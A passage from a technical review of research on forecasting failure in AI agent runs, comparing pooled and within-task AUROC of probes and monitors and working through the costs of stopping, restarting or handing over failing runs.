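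Two of the four rewards also included a small bonus for estimates near 50%, which Hathidara added to keep the agent from using only 0 and 100. With the standard Brier reward, this bonus changes the best estimate from p, the agent's chance of success, to (p + 0.2)/1.4, so an agent with no chance of success maximises its expected reward by stating 14%. This may be why average confidence stayed at 16% in those two variants but fell to about 8% in the others. The best estimate still rises with p, so the bonus doesn't change the order of the best estimates.

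TextWorld was only an apparent exception. Within-task AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.07 on the tasks where a direct comparison was possible, but this took the trained agent from slightly below guessing to about the level of guessing, at 0.51. An agent rewarded for stating its confidence in the right format, whether or not it was accurate, scored 0.52.

### Comparing attempts by the same model at the same task

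Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied foresight on a much larger scale, also in October 2026. They used four public collections of runs in which models had attempted the same tasks repeatedly:

- 80,036 coding runs by three Llama 3 models on 3,591 tasks;
- 67,074 coding runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B on 6,306 tasks;
- 6,834 runs by 17 models on 134 assistant tasks;
- 10,000 coding runs by two smaller open models, with ten attempts by each model at each of 500 tasks.

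Within-task AUROC in this study compares only attempts by the same model. Comparing different models on the same task would introduce another confound, because a forecaster can do well by recognising the stronger model. Shi and Assunção found this confound on SWE-bench Verified, where knowing only which model had made each attempt gave a within-task AUROC of 0.72, while predictors that read the runs scored 0.60 to 0.61. When the weaker model had succeeded and the stronger one had failed, the predictors' AUROC fell to 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

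Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained statistical models to predict failure from the first few turns of a run, using features such as message lengths, error words, repetition and the variety of tools. No task appeared in both the training and the test data. They compared these models with a difficulty score based only on the agent's success rate on the task, not on the current run.

| Runs | Predictor | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
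|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Difficulty score | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| | First 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| | First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| | First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| | First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Difficulty score | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| | First 2 to 20 turns | 0.66–0.67 | 0.49–0.50 |

The difficulty score had by far the highest pooled AUROC in both collections. On the assistant tasks, the results of a model's other attempts at a task gave a pooled AUROC of 0.89, the record of the current run gave 0.73, and the two together gave 0.92. The record of the current run therefore added little to the results of the other attempts.

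Published monitors had the same weakness. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt one called Automata and reproduced its pooled AUROC of about 0.80 on complete runs, but its within-task AUROC after one turn was 0.51. Another, EarlyEval, reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on the Qwen3-Coder runs before the agent had taken any action, when it could only have been recognising hard tasks. Its within-task AUROC was 0.49 to 0.52 after one step and still below 0.58 at the end of the run.

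They also measured how much a monitor gains from checkpoints set at a percentage of the run. These checkpoints reveal the run's final length, which alone had an AUROC of 0.61. Automata's pooled AUROC was 0.63 at the 25% point, but 0.57 at a fixed turn where it had about as much of the run to work from.

Probes of the models' activations did no better. On runs by the two smaller open models, the probes' average within-task AUROC was 0.51 over the first ten turns. For one model, there was enough data to rule out a score above about 0.55, but not a weaker signal. This casts doubt on how much the high early scores reported for probes in other work, such as *Doomed from the Start*, reflect foresight. However, that paper used simpler tasks and different models.

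### The same effect in single answers

Models' written reasoning shows the same pattern. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) analysed 192,315 answers by DeepSeek-R1 to maths problems. The results of other attempts at the same problem, without the text of the problem or the answer, predicted whether each answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.87.

Bulut also recreated a published probe that seemed to predict from an answer's first four tokens whether it would be correct. The probe's AUROC was 0.85 when attempts at different problems were pooled. When attempts at the same problem were compared, on 22 problems with 256 attempts each, it was 0.50, no better than chance. A later analysis found a real early signal in three of the problems. In two of those, the failed answers were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had sometimes answered without reasoning.

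Token probabilities are also better at separating easy questions from hard ones than at separating correct from incorrect answers to the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports that one such measure ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 80% of the time when the two answers were to different questions, but only 58% of the time when they were to the same question. About 99% of all pairs came from different questions, so the pooled AUROC was also 0.80.

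### Why foresight is weak at first

Early predictions may be poor because most failing attempts have not yet gone wrong. Shen and colleagues measured the chance of success at intermediate steps in 47 failed coding runs, and the largest drop in that chance came at a median of 28% of the way through. Only four runs had been lost within the first five steps. If those runs are typical, a monitor that flagged exactly the runs already lost by step five would have a within-task AUROC of only about 0.54. A better monitor could also use smaller drops in the chance of success.

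This fits the results on the Llama runs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that, across 63,657 runs that all lasted at least ten turns, within-task AUROC rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. Every measurement used the same runs, so the rise was not caused by short runs dropping out. Training a predictor specifically to rank attempts at the same task helped only slightly, giving an AUROC of 0.55 after five turns.

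Stronger models' failures were also harder to predict. Among the 17 models that attempted the assistant tasks, within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. The models differ in other ways, so capability may not be the cause. Either way, a monitor that works well on a weak agent may not work on a stronger one that replaces it.

Recognising a hard task is useful for choosing which tasks to attempt, while recognising a failing attempt is useful for deciding when to stop. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used recorded runs to simulate an agent with a fixed budget of 2 million tokens. The agent solved 162 tasks when it used estimates of difficulty to choose which to attempt, and 53 when it took them in turn. Stopping unpromising attempts after five turns would have required a within-task AUROC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93 to increase the number of tasks solved,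 but the early monitors they tested reached only 0.50 to 0.55.

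## Using forecasts to stop, restart or hand over a run

Someone running an agent can let the current attempt continue, drop the task, start a fresh attempt or give the task to a person. Suppose a success is worth V. The current attempt has a chance p of succeeding and will cost another c to finish. A fresh attempt would have a chance q and cost C, and a person would have a chance h and cost K.

| Choice | Expected value |
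|---|---|
| Continue | pV − c |
| Restart | qV − C |
| Hand over | hV − K |
| Drop the task | 0 |

The attempt should continue as long as pV − c is the largest of the four values. Money already spent doesn't appear in the table because no choice can recover it.

For example, suppose a success is worth $10, a full attempt costs $2, and finishing the current attempt costs another $1. A person would cost $6 and succeed 95% of the time. If the agent solves the task in 80% of attempts, but the current attempt has gone wrong and has a 20% chance of success, continuing is worth $1 on average after costs. Handing over to a person is worth $3.50 and restarting is worth $6, so restarting is best. If every attempt at the task has a 10% chance, including the current one, continuing is worth nothing and restarting loses $1 on average, so handing over is best because it is still worth $3.50.

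A restart is better than continuing only if

(q − p) × V > C − c.

Finishing the current attempt usually takes less work than starting again, so restarting makes sense only if q is higher than p. A forecast that reflects only the difficulty of the task lowers both by the same amount, so it can justify dropping the task or asking a person, but not trying again. The estimate of q should also account for earlier failures, because the time-horizon data showed that an attempt is less likely to succeed if the previous one at the same task failed.

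The table treats the decision as final, but it can be made again after the next step. Suppose success is worth $10 and an attempt has a 10% chance of success with $2 of work left. Finishing it loses $1 on average. But if the first ten cents of that work pays for a test that shows for certain whether the attempt will succeed, running the test and stopping if it fails gains an average of 0.1 × ($10 − $1.90) − $0.10 = $0.71.

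Waiting is often useful because clear signs of failure tend to come late. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) had three language models review failed dialogues and agent runs and rate each turn's relevance to the failure. Only 5% to 11% of turns got a high rating, and the first of these came 59% to 84% of the way through on average, depending on the benchmark. Their monitor maximises α × accuracy − (1 − α) × delay. One trained policy covers every value of α, so a user can choose a low value for earlier warnings or a high value for fewer mistakes without retraining.

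### What an alarm is worth

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts at $1 each, and 40% would succeed if left to finish. A monitor stops 20 of the 400 attempts that would succeed (5%) and 300 of the 600 that would fail (50%), so about 94% of its alarms are correct. Stopping an attempt saves $0.50 on average, and the monitor is free. The table compares four uses of the alarm with having no monitor. Each restarted task gets one fresh attempt, which runs to the end.

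| Use of the alarm | Successes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 400 | $1,000 |
| Drop the stopped runs | 380 | $840 |
| Restart them, 6.25% of fresh attempts succeed | 400 | $1,160 |
| Restart them, 40% of fresh attempts succeed | 508 | $1,160 |
| Hand them to a person ($6 each, 95% succeed) | 684 | $2,760 |

Abandoning the stopped runs lowers the cost per success from $2.50 to $2.21. But it saves $160 and loses 20 successes, so it is worthwhile only if a success is worth less than $8.

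The value of restarting depends on why the stopped runs were failing. If they were failing because the tasks were hard, fresh attempts would succeed only as often as the stopped runs would have, which is 20 times in 320, or 6.25%. Restarting would then replace the 20 successes lost by stopping and waste $160. If the failures were bad luck, fresh attempts would succeed 40% of the time and add a net 108 successes at about $1.48 each. Spending the money on new tasks yields one success per $2.50, so restarting is the better use of it only if more than about 26% of fresh attempts succeed.

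In every row with a monitor, 680 runs finish without an alarm and 300 of them (44%) fail, so the absence of an alarm is a poor reason to accept a result unchecked.

### Reflecting during the run or starting again

An agent that reports low confidence could also revise its plan within the same run. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes a method, AUQ, in which the agent pauses to reflect and makes a new plan when its stated confidence at a step drops below a threshold.

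Ou and colleagues instead wait for the final answer before deciding whether to restart. If the agent's confidence in its answer is below a threshold, it starts again, up to ten attempts in total. If no answer reaches the threshold, the software returns the one with the highest confidence. In a variant called BrowseConf-Neg, the agent sees its earlier low-confidence answers on each new attempt and is told to find a different one.

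Li and colleagues compared AUQ and BrowseConf-Neg using two models on their three research benchmarks. They set the threshold at 80% for AUQ and 90% for BrowseConf-Neg, and counted every step, including reflection and repeated attempts. For a similar number of steps, BrowseConf-Neg was more accurate in all six combinations of model and benchmark, and its accuracy kept rising with each additional attempt allowed. This result is consistent with the weak signal they found halfway through runs. They suggest that reflection adds little because the agents already change direction on their own.

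The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because restarting also produces several answers to choose from, which can help even without a good forecast. Ou and colleagues' results suggest that using confidence helps beyond providing more answers. On BrowseComp, gpt-oss-120b answered 33.8% of questions correctly in one attempt, 47.5% by majority vote over ten attempts, and 54.5% with BrowseConf-Neg, which averaged 3.9 attempts. The AUQ threshold may matter too, since *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* reports the best balance of reliability and cost at 90%, not 80%.

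Most of BrowseConf-Neg's gain came from restarting. Restarting without any information about earlier answers gave 52.1% accuracy. On the Chinese version of the benchmark, telling DeepSeek-V3.1 to avoid its earlier answers lowered its accuracy from 59.2% to 54.3%, probably because some of the answers it had doubted were right.

Restarting is also safer after a web search than after an action with lasting effects. In the run with the renamed account, a new attempt would have started with the wrong name already in place.

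### Interrupting an attempt that was going well

Stepping in during a run can rescue a failing attempt or ruin a good one. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a simple condition for when it helps. Let f be the share of runs that fail without any intervention, r the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d the share of the successful runs that it ruins. The success rate changes by

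f × r − (1 − f) × d,

which is positive only if f > d / (r + d).

A critic model with 0.6 billion parameters predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94. When it raised an alarm, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to the conversation. On HotpotQA questions, this lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate by 25 to 30 percentage points, from 64%. With the same critic, GLM-4.7's success rate fell by at most 4 points. No version of the intervention helped any of the three models on HotpotQA or GAIA.

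The high AUROC was measured on steps from only 21 test tasks, so the critic may have been recognising hard tasks, which isn't enough to decide when to interrupt a run. Vasudev and colleagues also estimate that even a perfect predictor would have added only 4 to 8 points, because the agents responded badly to correction.

The intervention did help where failure was almost certain. In a trial on 50 household tasks from ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B failed about 89% of the time. The intervention rescued about 12% of the failures and ruined about 56% of the successes. At those rates, intervening raises the success rate only if the agent fails more than 82% of the time. In the full test of 202 tasks, adding warnings raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a trial before deploying a critic, but this one had so few successes that it gives only a rough estimate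 of d, the share of successes the intervention ruins.

Wang and colleagues found a similar contrast while testing *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*. Feedback from Claude Sonnet 4 during the run raised a coding agent's success rate from 48.2% to 52.4% with Qwen3.5-9B, but lowered it from 66.6% to 63.4% with the stronger Qwen3.6-27B.

### Monitors trained on past runs

A separate monitor can learn from recorded runs with known results instead of relying on the agent's self-assessment. In *Doomed from the Start*, probes read the agent's internal activations after each of the first six rounds. Wang and colleagues use a small language model that reads the bug report and the last eight steps. During training, the model also learned to estimate how many of the failing tests the code so far would pass.

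*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small recurrent network that updates a running summary of the whole attempt after every step. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that see only the step number and the last three steps. Like the other monitors, the one in *StopLoss* leaves the agent unchanged.

| Monitor | Training data | Saving | Successes stopped | Use on other agents |
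|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Doomed from the Start* | 800 runs for each small model and text environment | 25–60% of tokens | About 10% | New probes for each model |
| Wang and colleagues | Runs by Qwen3.6-27B on 350 coding tasks | 15–20% of tokens | About 5% | Worked on three other models with new thresholds |
| Huang and colleagues | 4,233 to 24,077 runs per benchmark | Not measured | 7–13% | Not tested on new agents or tasks |
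| Liang and colleagues | Runs by two GPT-5.6 models on 4,867 coding tasks | Cost per solved task from 0.2% higher to 31% lower | 0–28% | Weaker on Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

The savings aren't directly comparable, because the monitors were run on different tasks and allowed different losses. When *Doomed from the Start* set a stricter limit of 5% on the successes lost, the savings fell to between 14% and 45%. Access to activations sometimes made a large difference. With Qwen3-1.7B on the simulated shopping site, the probes saved 42% of tokens at this limit, while a monitor that used only the agent's behaviour saved 10%.

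Wang and colleagues' monitor caught 30.5% of Qwen3.6-27B's failures and saved 1.8 times as many tokens as stopping runs by step count alone, under the same limit on stopping runs that would have succeeded. On Gemini 3 Flash, whose runs were not in the monitor's training data, it caught 22.7% of failures and saved 16.0% of tokens.

*PrefixGuard* caught more failures, from 56% on website tasks to 93% on customer-service tasks, averaged over several versions of the monitor. The version that predicts eventual failure also gave early warnings, with an average of 40% to 62% of the run remaining at the first alarm across all failed runs, counting missed failures as zero. However, every task in the test data also appeared in the training data, and the runs came from 39 different models. Terminal-Bench had nearly 400 runs for each of its 89 tasks. The monitor could therefore have learned which tasks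 and agents usually fail, and an alarm based on that wouldn't justify a restart.

### When a monitor pays for itself

A monitor also costs money to run. Let g be the share of the agent's spending that stopping avoids, m the monitor's cost as a share of that spending, and r the share of successes it stops by mistake. Liang and colleagues show that the cost per success changes by a factor of

(1 − g + m) / (1 − r).

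This is below 1 only if g > m + r. In the example with 1,000 runs, g is 16% and r is 5%, so the monitor must cost less than 11% of what the agent spends.

A better forecaster can still raise the cost per solved task if it is expensive to run. Liang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 judge runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified. It ranked the runs better than any other monitor in the study, with an AUROC of 0.75 among steps at similar cost. Using it avoided 16% of the agent's spending but added 45% in monitoring costs, so the cost per solved task rose by 35%. Each check by Claude Opus 5 cost about $0.08, compared with about $0.0002 for the main *StopLoss* monitor, an average of five small models.

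The table shows how the *StopLoss* monitor performed with two agents on two benchmarks. Liang and colleagues chose its threshold so that it would stop 5% of successful runs in a separate set.

| Benchmark and agent | Cost per solved task | Successes kept | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | −4.5% | 99.0% | 5.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.2% | 100% | 0% |
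| SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | −24.2% | 72.2% | 43.5% |
| SWE-bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −30.6% | 91.6% | 19.8% |

Cost per solved task is a misleading target if the solutions are valuable. In the first row, the agent's 425 runs cost $28.44 altogether. The monitor saved about $1.55 but lost three solutions, so it was worth using only if each solution was worth less than about 50 cents. In the third row, the cost per solved task fell by almost a quarter, but the agent solved 104 tasks instead of 144.

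### What a fresh attempt needs

Wang and colleagues tested whether restarting runs after an early alarm would solve more tasks. They let the monitor for Qwen3.6-27B stop up to 25% of the runs that would have succeeded, so that it would catch more of the failures. Restarting from scratch raised the success rate only from 66.6% to 66.8%.

For every 1,000 runs, the monitor stopped about 388, of which 228 would have failed and 160 would have succeeded. Fresh attempts rescued about 46 of the failures but lost about 44 of the successes, a net gain of about two. Of the fresh attempts, 42% succeeded, compared with the 41% that would have succeeded if the agent had continued, so q was almost equal to p in the restart rule. The monitor had picked out tasks that were harder than average, but a new attempt at them was barely more likely to succeed than the one it stopped.

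Passing on some of the old work improved the fresh attempts. In the full version of the method, the software saves the stopped attempt's code changes, and the agent can inspect, apply or ignore them in the new attempt. The software doesn't pass on the old conversation, so the agent doesn't see the reasoning that led to a mistake. About 55% of these attempts succeeded, which raised the overall success rate to 71.8%. The saved changes need to be complete. When the software stopped the old attempt as soon as the alarm went off, the restarts lost about 19% of the runs that would have succeeded, compared with 9% when it waited for the current edits to finish.

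The method used 44% more tokens than running each task once, which is about eight ordinary runs' worth of tokens for each additional task solved. On new tasks, the agent needed only one and a half runs per success. Using this many extra tokens on restarts makes sense for someone who needs these particular tasks done, but not for someone who can move on to others.

### How guarantees fail when conditions change

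Before using a monitor, a team can set its threshold to limit how many successful runs it will stop. Liang and colleagues take a set of successful runs, find the highest failure score each one received, and set the threshold so that at most 5% of these scores exceed it. They use the highest score because a single alarm ends the run. Limiting the errors at each check separately wouldn't be enough, because the errors can add up. If two checks each let 98% of successful runs through, between 96% and 98% pass both, depending on how many of the same runs the checks stop.

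*Doomed from the Start* describes a stricter procedure. After choosing all its thresholds, the team tests the finished monitor on new runs and uses it only if the results rule out a success-keeping rate below the promised level with 95% confidence. Suppose the monitor really keeps a share ρ of successful runs. The chance that it stops none of n successful test runs is then ρⁿ, so even a perfect test result rules out a rate of ρ or lower only if ρⁿ is at most 5%. A promise to keep 95% of successes requires at least 59 successful test runs, and a promise to keep 99% requires 299. For an agent that succeeds 20% of the time, 299 successes take about 1,500 runs. (The savings in the table come from a simpler version with a safety margin instead of this test.)

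Both procedures assume that future successful runs will resemble past ones, as they would if runs were randomly assigned to calibration and testing. Even then, the false-alarm rate can exceed its limit in a particular sample. Huang and colleagues aimed to raise false alarms on at most 10% of successful runs, but on customer-service tasks every version of their monitor did so on 11% to 13%. The versions all used the same calibration runs, so one unlucky sample could explain this.

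A change of tasks can do much more damage. With the same agent and threshold, the *StopLoss* monitor stopped 1.0% of successful runs on SWE-bench Verified and 27.8% on SWE-bench Pro. It ranked runs almost equally well on both (AUROC 0.62 and 0.61), so checking AUROC would not have revealed the problem. Most of the increase probably arose because the monitor gave successful runs on the harder benchmark scores more like those of failures. Liang and colleagues suggest that longer runs give the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm, but the median successful run had 16 steps on SWE-bench Pro and 13 on SWE-bench Verified, which means four checks instead of three. If each check had the same small chance of a false alarm, the extra check would raise the rate from 1.0% to only about 1.3%.

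Replacing the agent's model causes a similar problem. A monitor learns how a particular agent behaves when it is struggling, and another agent may behave the same way when its run is going well. At the eighth step on SWE-bench Verified, the *StopLoss* monitor had an AUROC of 0.63 for GPT-5.6 Luna, which had produced most of its training runs, and 0.58 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Setting a new threshold for Claude could not fix this, because a threshold doesn't change the order of the scores. Probes depend even more closely on the model, since they read the activations of one layer of one network. New tools could also make a monitor less accurate, for example by printing harmless warnings that resemble the errors in its training data.

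A better agent makes the monitor less useful, even if the monitor's error rates stay the same. Suppose the agent in the example with 1,000 runs improves from 40% to 80% success, while the monitor still stops 5% of successes and 50% of failures. It would then stop 40 successes and 100 failures, and the saving would fall from $160 to $70. Dropping the stopped runs would pay only if a success were worth less than $1.75, where the limit was previously $8.

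A team that uses a monitor also loses the data it needs to notice such changes, because it can't learn whether a stopped run would have succeeded. To keep measuring false alarms, the team has to let a random sample of flagged runs finish. In the original example, letting one in ten continue would give 32 finished runs with about two successes, too few to distinguish a 5% false-alarm rate from a 10% one.
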